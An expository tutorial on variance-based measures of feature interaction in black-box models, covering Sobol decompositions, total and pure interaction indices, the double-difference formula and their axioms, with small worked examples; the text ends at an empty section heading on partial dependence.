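# Variance-Based Measures of Feature Interaction in Black-Box Models

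## Interactions in a black-box model and the variance of its predictions

Two features of a predictive model interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For example, a model of blood pressure might add ten points for a salty diet if the patient is old but only two if the patient is young. Age and salt interact in this model, so no single number describes the effect of salt. Variance-based measures give the strength of an interaction as a share of the variance of the model's predictions. A value of 0 means no interaction, and 0.3 means the interaction accounts for 30% of the variance. These measures come from sensitivity analysis, a branch of applied mathematics that traces the uncertainty in a model's output back to its inputs.

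Much of the current interest in feature interactions concerns black-box models. A black-box model is a function that a user can run to get a prediction from a set of features, but whose steps are secret or too many to follow. A large neural network is a black box even when its developer publishes every weight, because nobody can look at millions of numbers and work out the rule they encode. Engineers often treat simulators as black boxes too. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses as its teaching example a small program that calculates the depth of a flood from eight inputs, including the flow of a river and the height of a dyke.

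Accuracy alone does not show that a black-box model is fit for use. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, point out that examining how a model works may yield a scientific insight, reveal a flaw that will make it fail on new data, or show that it treats some people unfairly. Interactions matter for all three. For example, a lending model can give two groups the same average score but penalize a late payment more heavily in one group, and only the interaction between group and late payment would reveal this difference.

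### Additivity and the double difference

Write f for the model and W1, W2 and so on up to WK for its features. The model is additive when its prediction is a constant plus a separate contribution from each feature:

f(W1, …, WK) = c + g1(W1) + … + gK(WK)

The functions g can be nonlinear, so an additive model need not be linear. In the flood example, Iooss and Lemaître fitted a linear formula to 100 runs of the program. It accounted for 98% of the variance of the flood depth but only 70% of the variance of a second output, the cost of the dyke. The remaining 30% could come from nonlinear effects of single inputs, from interactions, or from both, and a linear fit cannot distinguish these.

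Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define the absence of interaction for one pair of features at a time. W1 and W2 do not interact if f is the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on W1 and one that does not depend on W2. Each function may depend on all the remaining features. Similarly, three features have no three-way interaction if f is a sum of three functions, each of which leaves out a different one of the three.

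Four predictions are enough to check a pair at one point. Suppose a lending model gives 40 points to an applicant with low income and high debt. Higher income alone lifts the score to 60, and lower debt alone lifts it to 50. If income and debt do not interact, the two changes together must give 70. If the model gives 90 instead, then income is worth 20 points at high debt and 40 points at low debt. The gap between those two effects, 20 points, is the double difference:

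f(new W1, new W2) − f(new W1, old W2) − f(old W1, new W2) + f(old W1, old W2)

A nonzero double difference at any point proves that the two features interact. When the old and new values are close together, the double difference divided by the product of the two step sizes approximates a mixed second derivative. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, note that researchers in causal inference also commonly measure interaction this way, especially in experiments that vary several factors at once.

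Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output. A classifier that starts from log-odds of 0 and adds 2 for each of two symptoms is additive on the log-odds scale. Its four predicted probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and their double difference is −0.28, so the symptoms interact on the probability scale. Both scales are valid, but a claim that two features interact means little without knowing which one the analyst used.

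A small function will serve to try out each idea that follows:

f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3

Each of the three features is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. That gives eight equally likely inputs.

| W1 | W2 | f when W3 = +1 | f when W3 = −1 | Average over W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

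When W1 and W2 move from −1 to +1 with W3 at +1, the double difference is 5 − (−1) − (−3) + (−1) = 8. With W3 at −1, it is 3 − 1 − (−1) + (−3) = 0, so an analyst who tested the pair only there would report no interaction. For W1 and W3, the double difference is 4 when W2 is +1 and −4 when W2 is −1, so it averages to zero. Any summary over the whole range of inputs therefore has to keep positive and negative values from canceling. Squaring the values does this, and it leads to variance.

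### Variance and conditional variance

The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean. The eight predictions in the table have mean 0 and their squares add up to 56, so the variance of f is 56/8 = 7.

A conditional expectation is an average over only the cases in which a feature has a given value. When W1 is +1, the predictions are 5, 3, −1 and 1, which average 2. When W1 is −1, the average is −2. E[f | W1] is this average as a function of W1. It is random because W1 is random, and its variance here is 4.

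Conditional variance is the variance of the predictions within such a group. The predictions 5, 3, −1 and 1 have mean 2 and variance 5. In the group with W1 = −1, the predictions −3, −1, −1 and −3 have variance 1. The average of these two variances, written E[Var(f | W1)], is 3.

The averaging matters because the variance left after fixing a feature depends on the value chosen. With W2 fixed at +1, the predictions are 5, 3, −3 and −1, and their variance is 10, which is more than the variance of f. With W2 fixed at −1, the variance is 2. Learning a feature's value can therefore increase uncertainty about the prediction, if the other features matter a great deal at that value. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in the manual for the sensitivity-analysis package *sensobol*, give a practical reason for averaging over all values of a feature: nobody knows its true value in advance. The average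 can never exceed the variance of f, and for W2 it is 6.

These quantities fit together in the law of total variance:

Var(f) = Var(E[f | W1]) + E[Var(f | W1)]

For W1 this gives 7 = 4 + 3, and for W2 it gives 7 = 1 + 6. The law holds because a prediction's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its group's mean plus the group mean's deviation from the overall mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because deviations within a group sum to zero. The law splits the variance into the part W1 explains by itself and the part left over on average once W1 is known. Puy and colleagues suggest picturing this by plotting the predictions against one feature, cutting the plot into narrow vertical strips, and marking the mean of each strip. The explained part is how much these means vary from strip to strip.

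Variance is one of several measures of spread, and Puy and colleagues warn that it may be a poor one when the output is very skewed or has several peaks. Its advantage over measures such as the mean absolute deviation is that it can be split into contributions from individual features and their interactions that add up exactly to the total.

### Predictions and real outcomes

Every variance so far is a variance of the model's predictions over an input distribution chosen by the analyst. Real-world measurements enter, if at all, only through that choice. Mase and colleagues distinguish several questions that people group together as feature importance: whether changing a feature would change the real outcome, whether a model without it would predict less accurately, and whether changing it changes the prediction. Variance shares of f address the last question, which is sometimes exactly the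 one a user wants answered. If an algorithm relies on a feature with no causal effect, for example, the measure should show that reliance. This question is also easier to answer, because the analyst can evaluate f at any input, while estimating the average real outcome for given inputs requires real-world data.

The simplest difference between predictions and outcomes is noise. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, study an outcome Y that equals a function of the features plus an independent error, and they divide by the variance of Y. If Y is the small function above plus an error with variance 3, the variance of Y is 10. W1 alone then accounts for 4/7 of the variance of the predictions but 4/10 of the variance of the outcome, and all three features together account for only 7/10 of the latter. Noise also lowers an interaction's share of the variance,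 but it does not change the interaction itself. In their model, each unit has the same error in all four terms of the double difference, so the error cancels.

Errors in the model are harder to deal with. Friedman and Popescu observe that even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship. This happens when features are strongly correlated. If the real outcome depends on the square of one feature and a second feature is nearly a copy of the first, the product of the two predicts almost as well as the square. A learning algorithm may then use the product instead, which adds a false interaction to the model.

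In practice, people often seem to overlook the distinction. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 studies that used SHAP or LIME, two popular methods for attributing a model's predictions to its features. About 42.5% of the studies took the results as evidence about the real relationships in the data. When Wang and colleagues simulated data with known relationships, they found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for the explanations to match those relationships. Models that predicted almost equally well could give very different explanations, mainly because of correlation between features. SHAP and LIME are not variance measures, so these figures do not apply to variance shares, but the argument still applies because a variance share also comes from f alone.

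The gap widens where a model has seen no data. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) compares the double difference implied by a generative model's predictions with the true one, for combinations of two factors that the training data left out. Many functions agree on all the training data but imply different interactions for the missing combinations, so the model's built-in tendencies determine which interaction it predicts. The paper's title describes the result as hallucinated non-additive effects. The paper also notes that an error common to all four predictions cancels in the double difference, so a model may get an interaction right while its individual predictions are wrong.

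### The Sobol decomposition

The law of total variance splits the variance of f into two parts. The Sobol decomposition, also called functional ANOVA or the Hoeffding decomposition, splits it further until every set of features has its own part. The construction below requires the features to be independent.

Start with the overall mean, f0 = E[f]. Next take the conditional expectation given a single feature and subtract the mean:

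f1(W1) = E[f | W1] − f0

This is the part of W1 alone. For a pair, take the conditional expectation given both features and subtract everything already accounted for:

f12(W1, W2) = E[f | W1, W2] − f1(W1) − f2(W2) − f0

The part for any larger set S of features is likewise the average of f over all the features outside S, minus the parts of every smaller set inside S, including the mean. When S contains all K features, there is nothing left to average over, so the parts add up to f exactly.

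In the example, f0 is 0, f1 is 2·W1 and f2 is W2. The last column of the table gives E[f | W1, W2], and subtracting f0, f1 and f2 from it leaves the pair's part. At W1 = W2 = +1 this is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and at W1 = +1 and W2 = −1 it is 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. The other two rows give −1 and 1, so the pair's part is W1·W2.

The parts are uncorrelated because each part averages to zero over any one of its own features while the others stay fixed. For the pair, averaging f12 over W2 turns E[f | W1, W2] into E[f | W1] and f2 into zero, leaving E[f | W1] − f1(W1) − f0, which is zero by the definition of f1. The same argument works for larger sets, one size after another. Given two different sets, some feature belongs to one and not the other. Averaging the product of their parts over that feature first gives zero, because one part doesn't involve the feature and the other averages to zero. *On the separability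 of multivariate functions* (2013) proves this in two lines. The averaging requires independent features, because the distribution of the feature must be the same whatever values the others have.

When one squares f − f0 and takes the average, all the cross products vanish. The variance of f is then the sum of the variances of its parts:

Var(f) = Var(f1) + Var(f2) + … + Var(f12) + … + Var(f12…K)

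We can read the parts directly off the formula in the example only because a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal chance has mean zero. If we code the features as 0 and 1 instead, the function f = W1·W2 has mean 1/4. The part of W1 is (W1 − 1/2)/2, the part of W2 has the same form, and the part of the pair is (W1 − 1/2)·(W2 − 1/2). Each of the three has variance 1/16, so two thirds of the variance comes from single features even though the function is a pure product. This makes sense because switching W1 from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 1/2 on average over the values of W2.

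Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, who divided the variance of measurements on a finite grid of factors. Owen credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending it to general functions in 1948, which is the usual account. But Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, deals with U-statistics, which are averages of a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample. Hoeffding's biographers Fisher and van Zwet, in *Wassily Hoeffding*, date the decomposition of an arbitrary function to an unpublished paper of 1961. Ilya Sobol′ reached the same decomposition differently in 1969, by building f up from a fixed set of simple functions and then grouping the terms that belong to each set of features.

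Sobol′ indices appeared in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol′ (2001) called their introduction "more or less evident" and considered the real breakthrough to be an algorithm that estimates them from values of f alone.

### First-order, closed, total and pure interaction indices

Four kinds of index summarize the decomposition. Each is a sum of variances of parts, divided by Var(f), and each can also be written using conditional variances, without the decomposition. In the formulas, -S stands for the features outside the set S, and E[f | S] is the average prediction given the features in S.

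The first-order index of a feature is the share of variance due to that feature alone:

first-order index of W1 = Var(E[f | W1]) / Var(f) = 1 − E[Var(f | W1)] / Var(f)

On the right-hand side it is the fraction of the variance that one can expect to remove by learning W1 and nothing else.

The closed index extends the first-order index to a set of features S. It adds up the shares of the variance due to S and to every smaller set inside S, and equals Var(E[f | S]) / Var(f). For two features, it is the sum of both first-order indices and the interaction between them. Owen calls it the lower index.

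The total index of S adds up every part that involves at least one member of S, including interactions with features outside. Its conditional form is

total index of S = E[Var(f | -S)] / Var(f)

The total index of S is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when the features outside S, written -S, are fixed. It includes interactions between S and outside features because any effect that involves a feature in S can still vary. By the law of total variance, it equals 1 minus the closed index of -S. Iooss and Lemaître credit Homma and Saltelli with introducing total indices in 1996, while Owen finds both the lower index and the total index, which he calls the upper index, in Sobol′'s 1993 paper.

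The pure interaction index belongs to the part of S alone, without smaller or larger sets. For a pair it is

pure interaction index of W1 and W2 = (Var(E[f | W1, W2]) − Var(E[f | W1]) − Var(E[f | W2])) / Var(f)

Applying the law of total variance to each term turns the numerator into E[Var(f | W1)] + E[Var(f | W2)] − E[Var(f | W1, W2)] − Var(f), which in the example is 3 + 6 − 1 − 7 = 1. For larger sets, the signs alternate. With three features, we take the closed index of all three, subtract those of the three pairs, and add back those of the single features.

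Readers should check whether a paper uses S12, the usual symbol for a second-order index, for the closed or the pure index. In the sensobol manual, the text describes S12 as including both features' first-order effects, which would make it a closed index, but the formula subtracts those effects and so defines a pure index.

A feature's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, and the gap between them is the variance of all the interactions in which the feature takes part. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) recommends comparing the two as a quick diagnosis, because nearly equal values mean that the feature hardly interacts and a large gap means that it interacts strongly. If the first-order indices of all features add up to 1, the function is additive. In an example from Sobol′, the function is a product of eight factors, one per feature, and two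 features are much more influential than the rest. Those two have first-order indices of 0.329 each, and the other six have 0.021 each. These add up to about 0.78, which leaves about 0.22 for interactions. Half of that, 0.110, comes from the interaction between the two influential features.

The variance of a model's predictions has 2^K − 1 parts for K features. Ten features give 1,023 parts, 45 of them for pairs of features. Few analysts compute them all, and they commonly report the first-order and total index of each feature instead.

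### A feature that looks irrelevant alone

The example's nonzero parts are 2·W1, W2, W1·W2 and W1·W2·W3, with variances 4, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 7. For a single feature, the index of its own part and the closed index both equal the first-order index.

| Set S | Part | Index of the part alone | Closed index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 2·W1 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| W2 | W2 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
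| W3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| W1, W2 | W1·W2 | 1/7 | 6/7 | 1 |
| W1, W3 | 0 | 0 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| W2, W3 | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | 3/7 |
| W1, W2, W3 | W1·W2·W3 | 1/7 | 1 | 1 |

The first-order indices sum to 5/7, so interactions make up 2/7 of the variance. The total indices of the individual features sum to 10/7, which is more than 1 because each interaction counts toward the total index of every feature it involves.

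W3 has a first-order index of 0. The average prediction is 0 whether W3 is +1 or −1, so a plot of average predictions against W3 would be flat. But switching W3 changes every prediction in the first table by 2, upward when W1 and W2 have the same sign and downward when they differ. The total index includes this effect. The two predictions in each row are each 1 away from their average, so the conditional variance given W1 and W2 is always 1, and the total index of W3 is 1/7.

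Someone who relied on the first-order index might freeze W3 at +1 to simplify the model. The simplified predictions would be right in half of all cases and off by 2 in the other half, for a mean squared error of 2, or 2/7 of the variance. Sobol′ proved that the relative error from freezing a feature is never below its total index, and that if the frozen value is picked at random, the error is less than three times the total index with probability greater than one half. Here the relative error is exactly twice the total index for either value of W3.

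Gao and Zhao give a more extreme example, f = W1·W2, with the same +1 and −1 features. Both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. Each feature is statistically independent of the output, so a person who observed only W1 and the output would conclude that they are unrelated. Sobol′ suggests a chemical interpretation of the milder case, where two features have small first-order indices and a large joint one. If the features are the amounts of two elements, the important substances are probably compounds that contain both.

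All these shares depend on the distribution of inputs as much as on the function. Suppose f stays the same and the features stay independent, but W2 is now +1 with probability 0.9. The variance of f rises to 9.56, the share of W1 alone rises from 57% to 82%, and the share of W2 alone falls from 14% to 4%. The pure interaction index of W1 and W3 rises from 0 to 7%. Their joint effect changes sign with W2, so it averaged out under the even distribution but now only partly cancels. The variance of the part for W1 and W3 rises from 0 to 0.64, while that of the three-way part falls from 1 to 0.36. These two variances sum to 1 under either distribution. Dividing that sum by Var(f) gives the total interaction index of W1 and W3, which includes every part that contains them both.

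## Interaction as a difference of conditional variances

The total interaction index of two features includes every term of the Sobol decomposition that contains both. An analyst can calculate it without working out any of those terms, by comparing how much variance one feature removes before and after the other becomes known.

The running example, f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, has variance 7. For someone who knows only W3, the average conditional variance is still 7. Learning W2 next lowers it to 6, a reduction of 1. Learning W1 first lowers it from 7 to 3, and learning W2 then lowers it to 0, a reduction of 3. W2 therefore removes 2 more when learned after W1 than before it, a difference that would be zero if the two features did not interact. Dividing this difference by the total variance of 7 gives their total interaction index, 2/7.

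Let -W1 stand for all the features except W1. The calculation is then

total interaction index of W1 and W2 = (E[Var(f | -W1)] + E[Var(f | -W2)] − E[Var(f | -{W1, W2})]) / Var(f)

In the example, the three conditional variances are 6, 3 and 7. The features here are independent. Later sections cover covariates and dependence.

### Three forms of the index

Each term in the formula, divided by Var(f), is a total index. The formula is therefore the same as

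total interaction index of W1 and W2 = total index of W1 + total index of W2 − total index of W1 and W2 together

This is the inclusion-exclusion rule for overlapping sets. The total index of W1 sums all the parts that contain W1, and the total index of W2 sums all the parts that contain W2, so a part that contains both features appears twice when the two indices are added. The total index of the pair includes each part that contains at least one of the features once. Subtracting it from the sum leaves the parts that contain both, which is the definition of the total interaction index.

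A total index is also 1 minus the closed index of the remaining features. Substituting this gives a version made of conditional expectations only:

(Var(f) − Var(E[f | -W1]) − Var(E[f | -W2]) + Var(E[f | -{W1, W2}])) / Var(f)

In the example this is (7 − 1 − 4 + 0)/7, again 2/7. Zhang and Gao start from an equivalent expression when they estimate the index from data.

The remaining form uses the double difference. Draw an input at random, then draw a new value of W1 and a new value of W2 from the same distributions, and leave the other features alone. Write D for the double difference between the old and new values. Then

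total interaction index of W1 and W2 = Var(D) / (4·Var(f))

This identity comes from Liu and Owen (2006), *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions*. It follows from writing f as the sum of its parts in each of the four predictions. A part without W1 has the same value at (new W1, new W2) as at (old W1, new W2), and these two predictions enter D with opposite signs, so the part cancels. It cancels between the other two predictions for the same reason, and any part without W2 cancels by the same argument with the features swapped. Only parts that contain both features remain, and each contributes four terms, one for each combination of old and new values.

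D has mean zero, because swapping the old and new values of W1 reverses its sign, so its variance is the average of D². Expanding D² gives the squares of its terms and the products of different terms. Any two of the four terms from the same part use different draws of W1, W2, or both. Their product averages to zero over a draw that appears in only one of them, because a part averages to zero over any of its own features. Products of terms from different parts also average to zero, for the same reason that the parts are uncorrelated. Only the squares remain, and each averages to the variance of its part. The variance of D is therefore four times the combined variance of all parts that contain both features.

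The example confirms this. A fresh draw changes both W1 and W2 in one case out of four, and D is 0 in the other three. When both change, D is 8 or −8 if W3 is +1, and 0 if W3 is −1. The average of D² is therefore 1/4 · 1/2 · 64 = 8, and the index is 8/(4·7) = 2/7. For W1 and W3, D is 4 or −4 whenever both change, so the average of D² is 4 and the index is 1/7.

Gao and Zhao prove a related result that needs only three predictions. The first change in f comes from redrawing W1, and the second from returning to the starting point and redrawing W2 instead. The covariance of the two changes, divided by Var(f), is again the total interaction index. Although both changes start from the same prediction, their covariance is zero if the features do not interact. Each change then depends only on its own feature and the features held fixed throughout, and it averages to zero over draws of its own feature.

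The same method extends to larger sets. For three features, the triple difference is the double difference at the new value of W3 minus the double difference at the old value, which takes eight predictions. For any set S of |S| features, the divisor is 2^|S|·Var(f), because 2^|S| terms of each part remain. In the example, the triple difference is 8 or −8 when all three features change, which happens one time in eight, and 0 otherwise. Its average square is therefore 8, and dividing by 8·Var(f) = 8·7 gives 1/7. For a single feature, the contrast is the difference between two predictions, the divisor is 2·Var(f), and the result is the feature's total index.

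Inclusion-exclusion also extends to three features. The interaction index is then the sum of the total indices of the single features, minus those of the pairs, plus that of the triple. In the example, this gives 10/7 − 16/7 + 7/7 = 1/7. Few people compute three-way indices in practice. Zhang and Gao define the index only for pairs because they consider larger sets more complicated and less useful.

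### Total and pure interaction

In the running example the total and pure interaction indices disagree for every pair.

| Pair | Sum of the two total indices | Total index of the pair | Total interaction index | Pure interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1, W2 | 6/7 + 3/7 | 7/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| W1, W3 | 6/7 + 1/7 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| W2, W3 | 3/7 + 1/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

The total and pure indices differ because they average and square in different orders. Fruth, Roustant and Kuhnt point out in *Total Interaction Index* that one can fix all the other features, compute the variance of the ordinary two-way interaction in the function that remains, and then average that variance over the fixed values. With W3 at +1, the example becomes 2·W1 + W2 + 2·W1·W2, whose interaction has variance 4. With W3 at −1, it becomes 2·W1 + W2, which has no interaction. The average variance is 2, which is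 the numerator of the total interaction index. The pure index averages the functions first, so the coefficients of W1·W2, 2 and 0, average to 1, and the interaction has variance 1.

The coefficient for W1 and W3 is +1 when W2 is +1 and −1 when W2 is −1. The interaction disappears if we average this coefficient over W2 before squaring it, but not if we square it first.

So the pure index is the right one for a plot of the average prediction against two features. It gives the variance of the part of the plot that a sum of two curves, one for each feature, cannot reproduce.

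The total interaction index measures the error from replacing f with the closest function in which W1 and W2 do not interact. Such a function is a sum of one function without W1 and another without W2, so none of its parts contains both. The closest one keeps every part of f except those that contain both, and its mean squared error is the combined variance of the dropped parts. In the example, the closest function is 2·W1 + W2, with an error of 2/7 of the variance. For W1 and W3, it is 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2, with an error of 1/7, even though the pure index of that pair is 0.

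Unlike a pure index of 0, a total interaction index of 0 means that the two features do not interact at any inputs that can occur. However, total interaction indices overlap. The three-way part counts toward all three pairs, so the indices in the table sum to 4/7, even though all interactions together make up only 2/7 of the variance.

### How the index developed

According to Owen, Giles Hooker used this measure in 2004 to quantify the effect of removing from a black-box function all interactions that contain a given set of features. It is known as superset importance because it adds up the parts for the set and all its supersets. Liu and Owen instead wanted to know how hard a function is to integrate numerically, which depends on how many features its important parts involve. The double-difference formula was one of the tools they used.

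Fruth and colleagues use the index to find structure in a function. They draw a graph with one point for each feature and a line between any two features whose total interaction index is not zero, with thicker lines for larger indices. If a part of the decomposition has nonzero variance, a line joins every two of its features, so all its features lie in one fully connected group. The function is therefore a sum of smaller functions, one for each such group. When the groups share no features, an engineer can minimize each smaller function separately.

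They applied this to a simulation of sheet-metal forming with five inputs. After they removed the weakest lines, three inputs formed one group and the other two were unconnected. Building this structure into a kriging model, a statistical approximation of the simulator, cut its root mean squared error by 30%. A graph of pure indices would not have been safe to use this way. In the running example, it would show W3 as unconnected, so a sum of separate functions based on it would miss the three-way part.

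Gao and Zhao rediscovered the index while working on a question about genetics. Zhao (2026), in *A Counterfactual Perspective of Heritability, Explainability, and ANOVA*, recounts that they first defined heritability by comparing a person's trait with that of a hypothetical twin with newly drawn genes and the same environment. This definition gives the total index of the genes. They noticed that it credited genes for interactions with the environment, and when they tried to isolate that credit by inclusion-exclusion, they got the variance of a double difference. They sent a paper on the result to Art Owen, who told them that the index was Hooker's superset importance and that the formula was Liu and Owen's.

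### One Venn diagram for every index

Gao and Zhao then showed that the main Sobol indices all fit into a single diagram. Draw one circle for each feature. A set of features has its own region, inside the circles of its members and outside all the others, and the area of that region is the share of variance due to that set's part alone. The total area is 1. Each index is the area of some combination of regions:

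| Index of W1 and W2 | Area in the diagram | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total index | Inside at least one of the two circles | 1 |
| Total interaction index | Inside both circles | 2/7 |
| Pure interaction index | Inside both circles and outside all others | 1/7 |
| Closed index | Outside the circles of all other features | 6/7 |

The circle of W3 has area 1/7 and lies entirely in the overlap of the other two. This placement fits W3's role, since W3 matters only through its interaction with both other variables.

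Gao and Zhao call the formal version the explanation algebra. It consists of all the statements one can build from "explained by W1", "explained by W2" and so on using "and", "or" and "not". They prove that fixing the values of any one of the four indices in the table for every set of features uniquely determines the areas of all the other statements. For example, the areas of the unions determine the areas of the overlaps by inclusion-exclusion, and subtracting the overlaps of more features from those of fewer then gives the single regions. One can also read the diagram by picking one part of the decomposition at random, with probability equal to its share of the variance. The total interaction index of W1 and W2 is then the probability that this part contains both.

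*Sobol Tensor Trains for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Ballester-Ripoll, Paredes and Pajarola, 2017) had already described the indices as a set algebra, derived the total, closed and superset indices from one another by unions and intersections, and used this to store all of a model's indices in compressed form. Gao and Zhao's main contribution here is to treat the areas as a probability measure, so that familiar facts about probability also apply to variance.

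One of these facts is that total interaction indices form a hierarchy. The total index of a set is never larger than that of any pair inside it, because adding a circle to an overlap cannot make the overlap larger. If the index is 0 for a pair, it is therefore 0 for every larger set that contains the pair. With ten features, a single pair with an index of 0 rules out 255 larger interactions. Pure indices have no such hierarchy. For example, the pure index of W1 and W3 is 0, but the pure index of all three features is 1/7.

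This kind of screening matters because the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) fits an interpretable model, a sum of low-order functions, to a trained black-box model. Learning all the interactions at once would take too much computation when there are many features, so the method first queries the black box to find interactions it can leave out.

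The hierarchy does not hold in reverse, so interactions between every pair of features do not imply a three-way interaction. In Gao and Zhao's example, W1·W2 + W1·W3 + W2·W3, every pair interacts, but there is no three-way interaction if each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Another of their examples is a small neural network with a sigmoid, or S-shaped, activation:

f = 1/(1 + exp(10·W1 + 10·W2)) + 1/(1 + exp(10·W2 + 10·W3))

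No term contains both W1 and W3, so their overlap is zero for any distribution of the inputs. The overlap of W1 and W2 depends on the distribution. If the features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, it is about 1/8 of the variance. If they are +1 or −1, it is exactly 0, because switching W1 and W2 one after the other then lowers the first term in equal steps, from nearly 1 to 1/2 to nearly 0. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) therefore warns analysts to consider the input distribution before drawing conclusions about interaction strength.

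### Axioms for the total index

Why should anyone measure importance by the total index in the first place? Gao and Zhao answer with axioms. Suppose we want to give each set of features a score for how much of the output it explains. They require the following:

- Symmetry: the order in which one lists the features does not matter.
- Totality: the score of all the features together depends only on the output, and is never negative.
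- Continuity: that score changes continuously with the distribution of the output.
- Additivity for sums: if the output is W1 + W2, the score of the two features together is the score for W1 as an output plus the score for W2 as an output.
- Linearity: the score of all features except W1 is the average, over the values of W1, of their score in the model with W1 fixed.

The total index and its constant multiples are the only scores that satisfy all five axioms. A sixth axiom, that the scores of non-overlapping statements add up, extends the result to the whole diagram.

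The proof first uses the axioms other than Linearity to determine the score of all the features together. Under these axioms, the score must be a measure of spread that is never negative, changes continuously and adds up over independent sums. Gao and Zhao cite a 1999 theorem of Lutz Mattner that only variance and its multiples have these properties. The standard deviation, for example, doesn't add up, because independent variables with standard deviations 3 and 4 have a sum with standard deviation 5 rather than 7. The proof then uses Linearity to find the scores of smaller sets. With W1 fixed, only the other features can vary, so their score is Var(f | W1). Averaging over W1 gives E[Var(f | W1)], and repeating the step for more features gives E[Var(f | -S)] for any set S.

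Gao and Zhao call Linearity the key axiom, and much depends on it. We can compare three ways to score a set using f = W1·W2, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Shapley effect, covered in a later section, splits each joint contribution equally among the features involved.

| Score of a set | W1 | W2 | Both together | Implied overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed index | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
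| Sum of Shapley effects | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three scores satisfy every axiom other than Linearity, including the sixth, so only Linearity distinguishes them. Fixing W1 leaves either W2 or −W2, and W2 explains all of the variance in both cases, so its score must be 1.

Someone who prefers the closed index would object that the linearity axiom assumes the features outside the set are known. If W1 is unknown, learning W2 does not improve a forecast of f at all, so 0 is a sensible score. When variance is the measure of spread, the axiom's assumption is practically the definition of the total index, so the axiom cannot persuade anyone who does not already prefer that index. The negative overlap in the table is a better argument against using closed indices for the circles, because an area of −1 has no meaning as a share. That argument does not apply to the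 Shapley effect, which gives valid areas but leaves no overlap for interactions.

Linearity also requires a plain average of the conditional variances. In the running example, fixing W1 leaves a variance of 5 or 1, depending on W1's value, and an engineer who has to keep a machine safe in its worst state might reasonably care about the 5. The axioms make a good case for the total index if the question is how much a group of features matters on average when everything else is known, but they give little guidance on other questions.

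### What a share of variance leaves out

The indices square the interaction effect, so they don't show its sign. The functions 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 and 2·W1 + W2 − W1·W2 have identical indices, but a high W2 strengthens the effect of W1 in the first and weakens it in the second. If the features were two drugs, the combination would work better than expected under the first function and worse under the second.

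The index also does not show where the interaction occurs. Suppose one lending model has a double difference of 20 points for every pair of applicants, and another has a double difference of 200 points for 1% of pairs and 0 for the rest. Both have the same average squared double difference, though a regulator would treat them very differently.

The remedy is to look at the interaction itself. *ORACLE* (2025) divides each input of a trained neural network into a few levels, fits an ANOVA decomposition on the resulting grid, and produces a table of effects for each pair of features, which can be viewed as a map. Such tables need a convention about what counts as interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues warn in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that one can move effects freely between single-feature terms and interaction terms without changing any prediction, so two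 tables that seem to contradict each other may describe the same model. Their solution is to count as interaction only what single-feature terms cannot represent. The double difference avoids the problem because single-feature terms cancel in it, however one divides the effects.

A harder limitation is that the measured interaction depends on the scale of the output. The axiom of additivity for sums treats W1 + W2 as the standard case without interaction, so the analyst must choose a scale before applying the theory. For example, with features that are +1 or −1, the function exp(W1 + W2) takes the values 7.39, 1, 1 and 0.14, and the interaction accounts for 22% of the variance, but its logarithm, W1 + W2, has no interaction. The share also depends on the size of the effects. For exp(0.1·W1 + 0.1·W2) it is only 0.5%, because the exponential function is nearly a straight line over such a short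 range.

The same thing happens with the earlier classifier, which adds 2 to the log-odds for each of two symptoms. If each symptom is present in half of all patients, independently of the other, the interaction accounts for 14% of the variance of the predicted probability, although the log-odds are additive. If the classifier starts from log-odds of −2 instead of 0, the probabilities are 0.12, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.88, and the interaction is zero on both scales. The choice of scale depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to predict how many patients will fall ill needs probabilities, while someone studying how the classifier combines evidence would probably choose log-odds.

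Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the output. If raising one feature increases the prediction at one value of a second feature and decreases it at another, no such transformation can make the two features additive, because it would preserve both the increase and the decrease. W1 and W3 interact in this way in the running example. When W2 is +1, raising W3 increases f if W1 is +1 and decreases it if W1 is −1. Their total interaction index is 14%, which is smaller than the 22% interaction in exp(W1 + W2) that a logarithm removes.

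## Measures built on partial dependence

Many machine-learning tools measure interactions from the partial dependence plot, which analysts already use to show a model's average prediction against one or two features. Jerome Friedman introduced the plot in 2001. He and Bogdan Popescu later used it to build a measure of interaction in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, and most of the methods below modify that measure or try to correct its flaws.

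### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

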